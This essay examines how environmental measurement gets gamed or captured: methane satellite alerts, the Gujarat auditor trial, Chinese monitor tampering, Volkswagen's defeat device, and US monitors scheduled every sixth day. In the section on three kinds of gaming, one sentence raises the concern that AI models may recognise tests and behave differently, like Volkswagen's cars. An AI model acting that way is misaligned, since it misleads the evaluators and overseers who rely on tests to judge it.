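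By November, 13 countries were answering at least 80% of their alerts, and nine of those were answering all of them. But most alerts go to other countries. In June, ten countries had reached 80% while the global response rate was 13%. If both figures cover the same alerts, those ten countries received at most about 16% of the total (13 divided by 80). The global rate will stay low until the countries that receive most of the alerts start to answer.

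State ownership could make repairs more or less likely. A minister who controls the national oil company can order a repair, but a regulator may find it hard to punish a company its own government owns. Three of the six sources that stopped emitting in early 2026 were in Turkmenistan, where the state dominates the gas industry. But state companies produce much of the world's oil and gas, so some of the repairs would be theirs even if ownership made no difference.

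### The gas is sometimes worth saving

An operator may also fix a leak to sell the gas it would otherwise lose. At an illustrative price of $3 per million British thermal units, a tonne of methane is worth roughly $150. A leak of 1,000 kilograms an hour that runs all year then loses about $1.3 million of gas. A four-hour release at the same rate loses $600, which would hardly cover the cost of sending a crew. The incentive is also weak at oil wells with no pipeline to carry the gas away, and in countries that keep domestic gas prices very low.

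The best-known repair shows that a leak can go on for decades even when the escaping gas is valuable. UNEP reports that an alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak in Algeria, and that the repair had the same near-term effect on the climate as taking half a million cars off the road each year. In other announcements, UNEP equates about 50,000 tonnes of methane with a million cars, so the leak was probably releasing around 25,000 tonnes a year, or nearly 3 tonnes an hour. At $150 a tonne, that gas would be worth almost $4 million a year.

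This is also some of the better evidence that an alert can cause a repair. Intermittent plumes often disappear on their own, but a leak that has lasted for decades is unlikely to stop by coincidence soon after somebody reports it. This suggests that some large leaks continued because operators lacked information, or at least because no outsider had drawn attention to the problem. By the earlier inequality, an operator needs no threat of a penalty to make a repair that pays for itself.

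Some of the remaining sources will cost more to fix. In May 2026 UNEP extended the alerts to coal mines and landfills, which made up 33 of the 50 largest emitters in one of its analyses, according to Down To Earth's *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors* (2026). Stopping a gas leak may only require closing a valve, but a landfill needs construction work to cover it and pipe away its gas.

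More sensitive satellites will add alerts too. Carbon Mapper (2026), a non-profit that tracks methane from space, has agreed to supply UNEP with detections of leaks as small as 100 kilograms an hour in selected areas. That should help governments that already respond to alerts, but the others will only receive more alerts that they don't act on.

### Do operators repair major leaks within days?

Steinhardt's claim that operators now do this does not fit the figures. Detection and notification happen within days, but even the timetable that the IEA recommends for the most urgent leaks allows 30 days in total, including ten for the operator to find the source and either fix it or plan a fix. The timetable allows 90 days for the least urgent leaks, and no government has to follow it. Some permanent repairs take months or years, according to Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues.

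The claim that operators repair major leaks within days can't be true in general, because nearly nine in ten alerts get no response. Some operators probably do act that quickly, especially where the fix is cheap and a regulator is waiting for an answer. Short releases may also make the record look better than it is, since a plume that ends after a few hours looks the same from space as a quick repair.

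California may come closest to what Steinhardt describes. The state already requires oil and gas companies to inspect their equipment every quarter and repair leaks above ground, and large landfills must monitor and capture their methane. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) uses satellite images to tell operators about leaks that these rules cover. CARB's *California’s methane satellite helps stop 10 large leaks* announced the early results, but ten is a small number and there is no comparison with similar sites that got no alerts. It's therefore unclear how many of the leaks routine inspections would have caught anyway.

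*A new satellite to track a powerful climate change driver launches* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a second satellite launched in October 2026 lets the state check for plumes twice as often, and that officials also plan to use it to confirm repairs sooner. Phillips, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Detection to Mitigation* that operators' replies explaining their leaks also give the state a survey of why large releases happen, which could help the industry prevent them.

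### Two laws with consequences

The European Union and the United States have both passed rules that attach legal consequences to methane leaks, but by late 2026 neither set of rules had much force against the super-emitters that satellites find.

The EU's methane regulation, which became law in August 2024, requires oil and gas operators inside the EU to survey their sites for leaks. When they find one above a set size, they must normally try to repair it within five days and finish within 30. National authorities can fine companies that break the rules. But the EU imports most of its oil and gas, so most of the methane from its fuel supply escapes abroad, where its inspectors have no authority. The regulation therefore puts duties on importers, in stages:

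| Start date in the 2024 law | What importers must do |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Report what they know about how the producer measures and limits methane |
| January 2027 | Show that fuel under newer contracts comes from producers that measure, report and verify emissions to a standard equivalent to the EU's |
| August 2028 | Report the methane intensity of the fuel, meaning emissions relative to production |
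| August 2030 | Show that the intensity under newer contracts is below a maximum set by the EU |

By November 2026 only the first of these start dates had passed. The US government and gas companies had lobbied against the import rules, and in late 2025 the European Commission offered importers simpler ways to prove compliance. From 2027 an importer could face penalties if its supplier measures emissions badly, but a supplier that leaks a lot of methane can keep selling until 2030 as long as it measures the leaks well.

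The American Super Emitter Program gives oil and gas operators a legal duty to respond to reports of large methane leaks, which most recipients of a UN alert don't have. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the program in 2024 as part of a wider rule on oil and gas pollution. Organisations that the EPA has certified can report any release of at least 100 kilograms an hour that they detect with approved remote-sensing technology. The EPA checks the report and passes it to the operator, which must start an investigation within five days and report back within 15. The operator must also repair the leak if the release breaks another part of the rule.

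After a change of government, the EPA announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the wider rule, and it postponed the program until 22 January 2027. In late 2026 the program's future was doubtful. Congress had also created a charge on excess methane from large oil and gas facilities, starting at $900 a tonne, about six times the value of the gas in the example above. In 2025 Congress postponed the charge until 2034.

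### Old leaks stop and new ones start

A duty to repair leaks works only if the repairs last and someone keeps checking for leaks. Arvind Ravikumar and colleagues tested both conditions in *Repeated leak detection and repair surveys reduce methane emissions over scale of years* (2020). They surveyed 36 gas facilities in Alberta, Canada, with infrared cameras that make methane visible, and returned to some of the facilities six months to two years later.

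More than 90% of the leaks found in the first survey had stopped, but total emissions from leaks fell by only 22% because new ones had appeared. Emissions from vents, where equipment releases gas by design, fell by 47%. Much of that drop came from storage tanks whose emissions vary a lot, so it may have been partly due to chance. The study also had no comparison group of unsurveyed sites, so it can't show how much of the reductions the surveys caused.

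Still, the result suggests that operators who know exactly which component is leaking usually fix it, and that one survey is not enough. Most of these leaks would be too small for a satellite to detect, so people have to visit the site repeatedly to find them. California has quarterly inspections, but the companies are responsible for inspecting their own equipment.

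## Does it matter who takes the measurement and who pays?

A company that inspects its own equipment has a reason to find few faults. Many rules therefore require a third-party audit, an inspection by a firm that is neither the regulator nor the company. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors who worked on these terms often made up their results. When researchers chose and paid them instead, the same audit firms reported far more violations, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

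Measurement can be independent in several ways. Independence of appointment means the inspected party cannot choose or dismiss the measurer. Independence of payment means the measurer earns nothing from that party, through fees or other business. Independence of instrument means the party cannot tamper with the equipment, its surroundings or the data. An arrangement can have one kind of independence without the others, and some Chinese cities seem to have exploited whichever kind was missing.

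### Auditors who worked for the plants

The Gujarat High Court set up the state's audit scheme in 1996 to make up for failing inspections. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and the state pollution board.

The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. Yet the board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use in enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to end the scheme, arguing that the board ignored the audits.

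The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. An auditor who took every sample and had a laboratory analyse it would have lost money at these prices.

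In 2009 Duflo and colleagues began a two-year trial with the board at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
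4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges rechecked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors or showing the board the results.

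Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the rechecks found only 19% in that range. Auditors also reported too few very low readings. Many seem to have written down a figure that narrowly complied instead of paying to take a measurement, even at clean plants.

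Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of these audits. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to do so, which left a gap of about 5 percentage points between audits and rechecks.

Plants knew the date of each audit and could run more cleanly that day, so the 29% could overstate the lying. This probably explains little of the difference, because plants under the new rules also knew the date and their gap was much smaller.

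### The same auditors under both sets of rules

Duflo and colleagues could check whether the new terms had simply attracted more honest audit firms, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The difference across all auditors was 15 points.

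So firms that reported violations at plants assigned to them were passing similar plants that had hired them. Replacing the worst auditors would probably have done little, since the next firm would have faced the same incentives. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that extra income or taking part in a study made firms more careful, because either should have improved all their audits. The evidence is weaker in the smaller sample of audits that were rechecked to measure their accuracy. In that sample, the same-firm estimate is about a quarter smaller than the overall estimate and could be due to chance.

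The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. Testing each separately would have required many more plants, and they argue that some would fail alone. Without rechecks, a better-paid auditor could pocket the money or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business. A randomly assigned auditor would still skip the sampling if the fee didn't cover it.

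There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. At plants under the new rules, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but not at other plants. However, the bonuses were not assigned at random, so another change at those plants that year could have caused the jump.

### Why the dirtiest plants responded

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the drop was in water pollutants. The drop in air pollutants was small enough to be due to chance.

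Nearly all of the reduction happened among the dirtiest fifth of readings, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the board's pattern of penalties. The board warned of closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit. The audit scheme was also supposed to cover every eligible plant every year, including the very dirty ones that the extra random inspections had seldom reached.

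The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings, the estimate falls from 0.21 to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also high. But random assignment can put several such plants in one group by chance, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.21.

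The board later rewrote its rules. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the January 2015 scheme provides for random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors. India's national clean air programme has encouraged other states to copy it. But the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could shrink if the people doing the rechecks colluded with the auditors.

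### Automatic monitors in China

Chinese city governments had a reason to report clean air. Since 2005 the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, and it relied on local officials for the data. After declaring a "war on pollution" in 2013, it built automatic monitoring stations in nearly every city.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to automated monitoring to estimate how much local officials had been under-reporting pollution. Cities switched on different days, and in each of 654 comparisons the researchers looked for a sudden jump in reported coarse particulates (PM10) on the day of the switch. Weather, industry and traffic also affect pollution, but there is no reason for their effects to coincide with the day a city changes its monitors. A jump that recurs across many cities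 and dates therefore almost certainly comes from the reporting. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities, and that 33 cities had increases too large to attribute to chance. Under-reporting was therefore widespread, although many of the estimates are too imprecise to show that a particular city was cheating.

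Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up with other weather data and other ways of adjusting for the weather. They also checked satellite measurements of haze, which should not jump if only the reporting changed. Haze did jump in part of the sample with one alternative set of weather variables, but the jump was too small to matter, and there was none in the full sample. They concluded that the original finding stands, which seems right because a negligible change in the air can't explain a 35% change in the readings.

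Residents seem to have responded to the new figures. Online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%. Greenstone and colleagues report that such searches strongly predict purchases. The launch of a new monitoring system may also have drawn attention to air pollution, so the higher readings might not explain the whole increase.

### Did cleaner air follow?

A rise in reported pollution is evidence of more honest reporting, but it doesn't establish that the air got cleaner. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, find that monitors led local officials to take more action against polluting firms and to target it better, and that overall pollution fell. The effects came from officials whose careers depended on performance, and they were stronger where the data were harder to manipulate.

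The improvement was modest, an estimated fall in fine particulates (PM2.5) of 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms per cubic metre. Part of it may be due to disproportionate effort around the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* finds that pollution fell by 3.2% next to automated monitors relative to places farther away, because local governments concentrated on the areas near them. The study used remote sensing, so doctored ground readings can't explain the result. People living near a monitor got cleaner air, but a city's official figures would exaggerate the improvement elsewhere.

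### When the operator has a second contract

Tampering continued after automation because cities still ran the stations. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed nearly all the stations to six private firms. It chose the firms by tender, gave each a set of cities spread across several provinces, and covered the operating costs. Local governments no longer appointed or paid the people running the monitors.

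Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform many cities created a new financial tie with the firm that ran their official stations by giving it more of their other monitoring work. Local governments also buy monitoring equipment and services for industrial zones and less urban areas, and the same six firms sell them. Among cities and firms that did business at some point, the chance of a contract in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points more for the city's own operator than for the other five firms. The average chance before the reform was 12.5%.

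After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, but satellite estimates for the same areas did not change significantly. The growth in contracts came from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion, which supports the idea that officials wanted better figures to advance their careers.

The contracts were not assigned to cities at random, and satellite estimates are imprecise enough to miss a real improvement of a few per cent. But the ground and satellite readings followed similar paths before the contracts and diverged immediately afterwards. Collusion explains this better than cleaner air does, although the study has no direct evidence of an agreement between a city and an operator.

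It is less clear how much harm the contracts did. Fisman and colleagues estimate that, in cities with high initial pollution, the contracts cancelled out 65% to 130% of the improvement that monitoring had brought. This rough calculation divides their estimate by one from Axbard and Deng, which covers the earlier introduction of real-time monitors, not the 2016 reform. The distortion in the readings was much smaller than the 35% that automation had uncovered, so the cities seem to have regained only part of their former influence over them.

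Enforcement also moved away from the stations. After a contract, plants within 15 kilometres of a station became less likely to receive an air pollution penalty than plants 30 to 45 kilometres away. Most of this gap arose because the distant plants, which tend to be smaller and cleaner, received more penalties, not because nearby plants received fewer.

### Monitors at American embassies

A local government does not control a monitor on the grounds of a foreign embassy. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly PM2.5 readings from American and local stations in five Chinese cities between January 2015 and June 2017. They found evidence that local stations in four of the cities under-reported pollution, particularly when the air was at its worst.

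Readings from stations in different parts of a city can differ without any manipulation, for example when smoke drifts past one station. Turiel and Kaufmann looked for temporary breaks in the usual relationship between the stations' readings and found more than chance would produce. They stress that their results do not overturn other evidence that China's air had improved.

The US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly PM2.5 readings in 2008, and the State Department later extended this to dozens of other cities. The economists Akshaya Jha and Andrea La Nauze estimated in 2022 that PM2.5 fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in cities where an embassy started monitoring. An embassy cannot fine polluters, so the effect would have to come from public pressure, embarrassment or better information for local officials.

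There are good reasons to be cautious about this estimate. The State Department did not choose cities at random, and it may have favoured places where concern about pollution was already growing and the government was about to act. The estimated effect is also several times larger than the one Axbard and Deng found for China's official monitors, which were tied to officials' promotions. This makes it harder to believe that publicity alone had such a large effect. The estimate could still be right if many of the embassy cities had no credible monitoring before, since the first reliable reading probably matters more than later ones.

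In March 2025 the State Department stopped sending its embassies' air-quality readings to public websites and apps, citing a lack of funds, though it told embassies to keep the monitors running. Residents of some cities lost their main source of readings that their own government did not control. Researchers can now test whether publication had been holding pollution down. If it had, satellites should eventually show the air getting worse in cities with no other trusted monitor, compared with cities that have one.

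### How influence gets back in

Each arrangement leaves the inspected party a different way to influence the readings.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the measurer | Who pays | Remaining way to influence the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gujarat audit | The plant | The plant | Hire a more lenient auditor |
| Reformed Gujarat audit | A lottery | A central fund | Bribe the auditor, or run cleanly on the day |
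| Automatic station run by a Chinese city | Local government | Local government | Interfere with the sensor |
| Chinese station run by an outside firm | Central government | Central government | Give the firm other work |
| US embassy monitor | US government | US government | Press Washington to stop publishing |

The Gujarat reform did not change the auditors' equipment. Auditors used the same sampling methods as the colleges that rechecked their work, and their reports improved because they now had a financial reason to measure honestly. Better equipment would not have helped much while plants could hire auditors who would ignore its readings. Surat's continuous monitors had a similar weakness in 2017, when plants paid the vendors who calibrated them and the readings were too low.

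China's experience suggests that, to be independent, a measurer must earn nothing from the parties it inspects. The central government could have barred the six firms from selling to the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues speculate that it did not because the firms might then have refused to bid. That risk is serious where only a few companies have the necessary skills and the parties they inspect are also their best customers. An alternative would be unannounced rechecks by someone who sells nothing to the inspected parties, which had already worked in Gujarat as part of the package.

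Random assignment also has drawbacks. Sampling a chimney takes a day, and one qualified auditor can do it about as well as another. Financial auditors need much longer to get to know a client, as would auditors of AI developers, and randomly reassigning them every year would waste much of what they learned. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. This gives auditors time to learn the work, but it also gives clients more time to win them over.

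## What happens when polluters know when and how they will be tested?

Even an independent inspector needs a repeatable test. American fuel-economy rules rely on tests in which a car runs on the rollers of a chassis dynamometer. EPA's *Testing at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory* compares these rollers to a treadmill for cars. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while a hose on the tailpipe collects the exhaust. Technicians then use the exhaust's carbon content to calculate how much fuel the engine burned.

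According to an engineering paper, *Improving the Measurement of Chassis Dynamometer Fuel Economy*, this calculation is at least as accurate and repeatable as measuring the fuel directly. Results still vary, partly because drivers don't follow the pattern identically. But the test is consistent enough for the EPA to check a carmaker's figures, whereas on an ordinary road the company could blame any discrepancy on traffic or the weather. The results go on a new car's window label, and they help determine whether a company meets the national fuel-economy standard and whether a model incurs the "gas guzzler" tax.

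In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026), Steinhardt credits the dynamometer with making the 1975 fuel economy standards possible. It would indeed have been hard to fine a company for missing an average that nobody could reproduce. But the Arab oil embargo, which began in 1973, probably explains the timing better, because the EPA was already using dynamometers to test exhaust when Congress passed the standards.

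Carmakers also know exactly what to prepare for when a test is fixed. The EPA publishes the speed patterns, and the highway one stays below 60 miles an hour. The older emissions test poorly represented fast, aggressive driving and air conditioning use, so regulators added tests for both from the 2000 model year, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *International Test Cycles for Emissions and Fuel Economy*. When the EPA later proposed more realistic fuel economy labels, in *Motor vehicles; fuel economy labeling*, it did not change the test for the national standard. Changing that test would have made the standard harder or easier to meet, even if the required miles per gallon stayed the same.

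### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. One kind of equipment for removing them makes the engine burn extra fuel, and another uses up a fluid that needs refilling. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, software that ran the NOx controls at full strength only during a test.

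According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, for example, a car can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel. If the inputs matched the official test, the software selected the clean setting. Otherwise, NOx emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit.

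The discovery was partly an accident, because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. In 2013 it paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road with portable analysers. The engineers drove one of the cars from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the portable equipment was not at fault. Both Volkswagens passed when CARB, California's air regulator, tested them in its laboratory, so broken parts were also an unlikely explanation.

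After the engineers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen offered technical explanations, and that December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. CARB tested updated cars and still found too much NOx on the road. It then ran one part of the standard test repeatedly on the rollers, and emissions rose as the run continued. None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for this. CARB and the EPA refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels for sale until it could explain the readings. On 3 September 2015, 16 months after the engineers published their results, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a defeat device.

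By 2020 the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion worldwide. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American courts sent two of its employees to prison.

Volkswagen should have known that such software was risky. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines had agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over software that let emissions rise on the motorway. But as the earlier inequality implies, even a huge penalty does little to deter a company that thinks detection is very unlikely, and for six years Volkswagen had little reason to expect to be caught.

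Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. A week after announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers it would add driving patterns they could not predict. From September 2017 the EU required new models to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as a laboratory test, although at first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine a maker up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

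The EU began work on the road test years before the scandal. In 2011 the Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars exceeded the NOx limits on the road by a wide margin. European officials therefore knew about the gap before the Americans did, but no carmaker had to account for it until American regulators threatened to keep Volkswagen's cars off the market.

There is reasonable evidence that road testing reduces emissions. Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, have recorded much less NOx from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones. The car's software cannot prepare for such a sensor. But lawsuits and bad publicity also gave carmakers reasons to cut emissions, so the test may not explain the whole drop.

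### The gap between the laboratory and the road

Carmakers can also legally get test results that understate fuel use. The ICCT compared official fuel consumption figures in Europe with drivers' own records and company fuel-card data. It found that new cars used about 8% more fuel than the official figure in 2001 and about 39% more in 2017.

This gap wiped out most of the apparent progress. The average new car's official carbon dioxide emissions fell 30% over the same period, from about 170 grams per kilometre to 119. Adding the gap to each figure gives roughly 184 and 165 grams, a fall of only 10%. The exact figures are uncertain because the drivers who keep records are not a random sample, but the gap grew too much for that to explain it.

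An unrealistic test can explain why there was a gap, but not why it grew so much, and driving habits did not change nearly enough to explain the growth either. In those years, several governments tied car taxes to the official figure, and from 2009 EU law set each carmaker a target for it. These policies gave carmakers a strong reason to use the freedom the test allowed, for example by pumping up the tyres or starting with a fully charged battery.

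The EU introduced a longer and faster laboratory test with stricter rules in 2017. Using German drivers' records, the ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption under this test was about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. Carmakers may have learned how to get lower figures on the new test. Part of the increase may also be due to carmakers' incentive to report high official figures before 2021, when the EU was using them to set later targets, since higher figures would have made the early gap smaller.

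New European cars must now carry meters that record the fuel they use. In 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than the official figure and diesels about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, emitted about three and a half times their official figure for carbon dioxide. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated in 2025 from official meter data that the ratio had risen to almost five for plug-in hybrids registered in 2023.

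Most of the error for plug-in hybrids comes from overestimating how much people drive them on electricity. According to Transport & Environment, the official calculation assumed that drivers covered 84% of their distance on electricity, while the meters implied 27%. A car that emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing from its tailpipe on electricity would average 24 grams at 84% electric driving and about 110 grams at 27%. This gap can arise without cheating, but carmakers gain from it because low official emissions help them meet their targets. In 2025 the EU began lowering the assumed electric share in steps.

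The meters record all of a car's driving, so there is no separate test for its software to recognise. So far, though, the EU has used them to track the gap between test results and real-world driving, not to decide whether a carmaker has met its target. If the readings start to determine fines, carmakers will have a reason to interfere with the meters too.

### Goodhart's law and three kinds of gaming

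Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy, but the same thing happened with cars. A low laboratory figure used to be a fairly good sign that a car would use little fuel on the road. Once taxes and targets depended on that figure, carmakers looked for ways to improve it that were cheaper than real fuel savings.

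The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee studied who loses when carmakers game emissions tests in Europe. Gaming misleads buyers, but it may also lower the price of their cars because it is cheaper than better technology. In most of their simulations, buyers benefited overall but the climate did not, which makes it harder to rely on customers to check scores on the public's behalf.

Polluters can game a test they know about in at least three ways:

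- **Recognising the test.** A polluter behaves differently under test conditions, as Volkswagen's cars did. Gasser and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI models. Tuning a car for the laboratory is a legal relative of this.
- **Timing.** A polluter runs cleanly when the instrument is on and less cleanly when it is off.
- **Withholding data.** Whoever operates the instrument leaves out the readings that would look worst.

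Road tests and on-board meters address the problem of vehicles recognising when they are being tested, but they would do little about an instrument that runs only on known days or that its operator can switch off. American air-quality monitoring has had both weaknesses.

### Monitors that run one day in six

The EPA uses ground monitors to decide whether each county meets national limits on particulates. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and, if it keeps failing, can lose federal money for roads. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch, so running them every day is expensive. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year to run every sixth day and $41,000 to run daily. It therefore let many sites run every sixth day and published a calendar of those days each year.

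Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare particle pollution on days when ground monitors were running with the five days between, when they were not. The satellite passes over in the morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Across 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

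Neither the weather nor the economy runs on a six-day cycle, which makes the calendar the most likely cause. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to follow it:

- Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap.
- More than 800 sites that measured other toxic pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar but with no legal limit to meet, showed none either.
- At 490 sites where the six-day monitor closed down, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure.

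After these closures, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others. So people seem to have been cutting pollution because those days were monitored, rather than shifting it to other days.

The cuts averaged only 1.6%, but they came when they were most useful. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particulate level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap after a month of clean air. To produce this pattern, someone would have to know the recent readings and be able to influence several polluters at once. Zou thinks this is more likely to be local governments than individual factories.

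Zou found some direct evidence that local governments were involved. Cities issue warnings on days when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. In one earlier study, such warnings reduced traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area by 3% to 3.5%. Among 6,232 warnings nationwide, cities were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. But Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar affected only about 100 of the warnings, far too few to account for the whole pollution gap. Local officials may also have spoken to factories, but Zou could not observe this. Gaps were more common in places with a lot of wood-product manufacturing. These plants often have spare capacity, so they can slow down for a day more easily than a power station can.

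### The Inspector General's figures

Later figures from the EPA's Office of Inspector General suggest a larger gap, but they come from a cruder method. The office's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Fine particulate levels were about 9% higher on days when sites on a one-in-three-day schedule were offline, and about 4% higher when daily sites were offline. The result for one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive.

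These results are difficult to reconcile with Zou's. He found a clear gap at one-in-six-day sites but a statistically insignificant gap of less than 0.3% at one-in-three-day sites. His data end in 2013 and the Inspector General's begin in 2014, so behaviour may have changed. But Zou's comparison is more convincing, because the Inspector General's national comparison did not adjust for weather or season or exclude wildfires. It also relied on a model that combines satellite data with readings from the ground monitors, so the model loses an input when a monitor is off. I suspect this could shift its estimates even if the air stays the same.

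A site-by-site check by the Inspector General provides stronger evidence of a problem at intermittent sites. Pollution was significantly worse when the monitor was off at 151 of the 423 intermittent sites, and significantly better at only 17. Chance alone should have produced similar numbers in both directions. At daily sites the numbers were 22 and 24, so there is little sign of a general problem there. With a looser statistical threshold, however, more daily sites had dirtier air on offline days than had cleaner air.

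The Inspector General cautions that these results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. The results could still affect decisions, because 31 of the 173 sites where the air was worse when monitors were offline would go from meeting the 2024 limit to failing it if the official figures accounted for the gap. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the Inspector General.

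In 2017 Texas gave a company even better information for timing its emissions by sending it readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes. A news report that the Inspector General cites alleges that the company used the readings to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

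Measuring more often is the best-supported way to keep polluters from timing their emissions around tests. Zou found no pollution gap at sites monitored daily, and no sign of gaming where a monitor that ran every sixth day stood beside a daily one. States have moved towards more frequent measurement anyway, partly because automatic instruments have improved. The share of fine-particulate sites that run intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

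In December 2024 the EPA also agreed to stop posting the calendar on its public website, but this probably won't achieve much. State and local agencies still receive the calendar, and they are the ones Zou suspects of coordinating the cuts. Anyone with an old copy can also work out future dates by counting forward six days at a time, unless the EPA changes the cycle. Random days would be harder to predict, but technicians need some notice to collect the filters, and a local agency that knows the days could pass them on.

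### Missing readings on bad days

Even a monitor that runs every day can miss pollution if its operator can switch it off. State and local agencies run most American air monitors, and the EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings every three months. The same agencies often forecast air quality, so they know when a bad day is coming.

Suppose a monitor is meant to run for 90 days, and the particulate level is 10 micrograms per cubic metre on 75 of them and 30 on the other 15. The true average is 13.3, which is above a limit of 12. If the agency has no readings from the 15 high days, it still has 83% of the planned readings, but the recorded average is 10 and the area passes.

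Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for this pattern after a suspicious episode in New Jersey. In September 2013, political aides closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge in revenge, causing a five-day traffic jam. A pollution monitor on a nearby Jersey City fire station recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault, which may well be right, since the monitor stopped three days before the lanes closed.

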